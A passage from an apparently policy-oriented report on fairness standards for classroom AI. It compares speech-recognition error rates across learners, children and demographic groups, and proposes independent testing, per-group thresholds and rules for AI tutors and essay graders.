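| MOSS (2026) | 21.8% | 38.8% | 17.0 | 1.8 |
| MOSS with classroom training | 13.5% | 24.0% | 10.6 | 1.8 |
| Muse (Meta, 2026) | 12.8% | 22.9% | 10.1 | 1.8 |

The gap between learners and teachers has more than halved in percentage points, and errors for learners have fallen from 51 to 23 per 100 words, a large practical improvement. But every one of these systems still makes 1.8 times as many errors for learners as for their teachers. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that it had halved the gap even though learners' relative disadvantage had not changed. A standard should specify whether it means the difference or the ratio, or better, set a maximum error rate for learners.

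MOSS improved that much after training on under 16 hours of corrected recordings from similar lessons, a small amount by AI standards, and adding larger collections of other bilingual speech brought no further improvement. A state that wanted better speech tools for its English learners might do well to pay for a modest set of recordings of them, with consent, and let vendors use it. The lessons came from a university and a tutoring platform, though, so the exact error rates are weak evidence of how well MOSS would work for seven-year-olds learning English.

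Speech recognition is even less accurate for children. *Arabic Little STT* (2025) found that Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 66% on Arabic-speaking children. An older version of Whisper had a rate of 82% on the children's speech, compared with 18% to 56% on recordings of adults. A school that relied on a vendor's figures for adults would badly overestimate how well the tool worked in its classrooms.

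Group figures can also mislead in the other direction. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 8.2% for native English speakers and 3.8% for native Mandarin speakers. The native English speakers were disproportionately Black and Native American, and the difference probably reflects how poorly the software handles their speech, not any advantage in speaking Mandarin. A regulator that looked only at first language would have missed who was being harmed. With a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B, the ratio of the two groups' error rates fell from 2.2 to 1.1.

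### What an enforceable standard would contain

These results suggest that a single accuracy figure for "classroom AI" would not work, even with a minimum for each group. What counts as an error has to depend on the tool:

| Tool | What to measure | How to divide the results |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor | Correct explanations, and answers given away too early | By the language the pupil uses |
| Essay grader | Agreement with trained markers, and whether it marks too high or too low | By first language, among essays with the same human mark |
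| Speech recognition | Correct spoken answers that the software marks wrong | By age, disability and English-learner status |

The minimum accuracy should depend on what the tool replaces. A state could require an AI grader to agree with a trained marker about as often as two trained markers agree with each other, for each group of students. Demanding 99% agreement would be unreasonable, because human markers disagree too. Arithmetic questions have definite answers, so it seems fair to require an AI tutor to get at least 95% of them right.

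An outside body should run the tests, because a vendor that picks its own questions and thresholds, as the AI Act allows, can usually find a combination it passes. Like a district testing under its own contract, the outside body would need to keep its questions secret and retest after the model changes. It should also publish the sample size beside every result. When a group is too small for a clear result, it could publish "not shown to meet the standard" instead of a pass, so that a school would know there was no good evidence about the tool in Tigrinya, for example.

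A vendor could avoid a fine by switching off every language in which its tutor scores below 90%, much as Berkeley withdrew its free lectures. To limit this, a state could set two thresholds. Below 90%, the vendor would have to warn pupils and teachers, and would lose part of its fee until the tutor improved. Below 70%, it would have to withdraw the tutor in that language. Essay graders should not get this leeway, because pupils can't ignore an inaccurate mark the way they can ignore a bad tutor.
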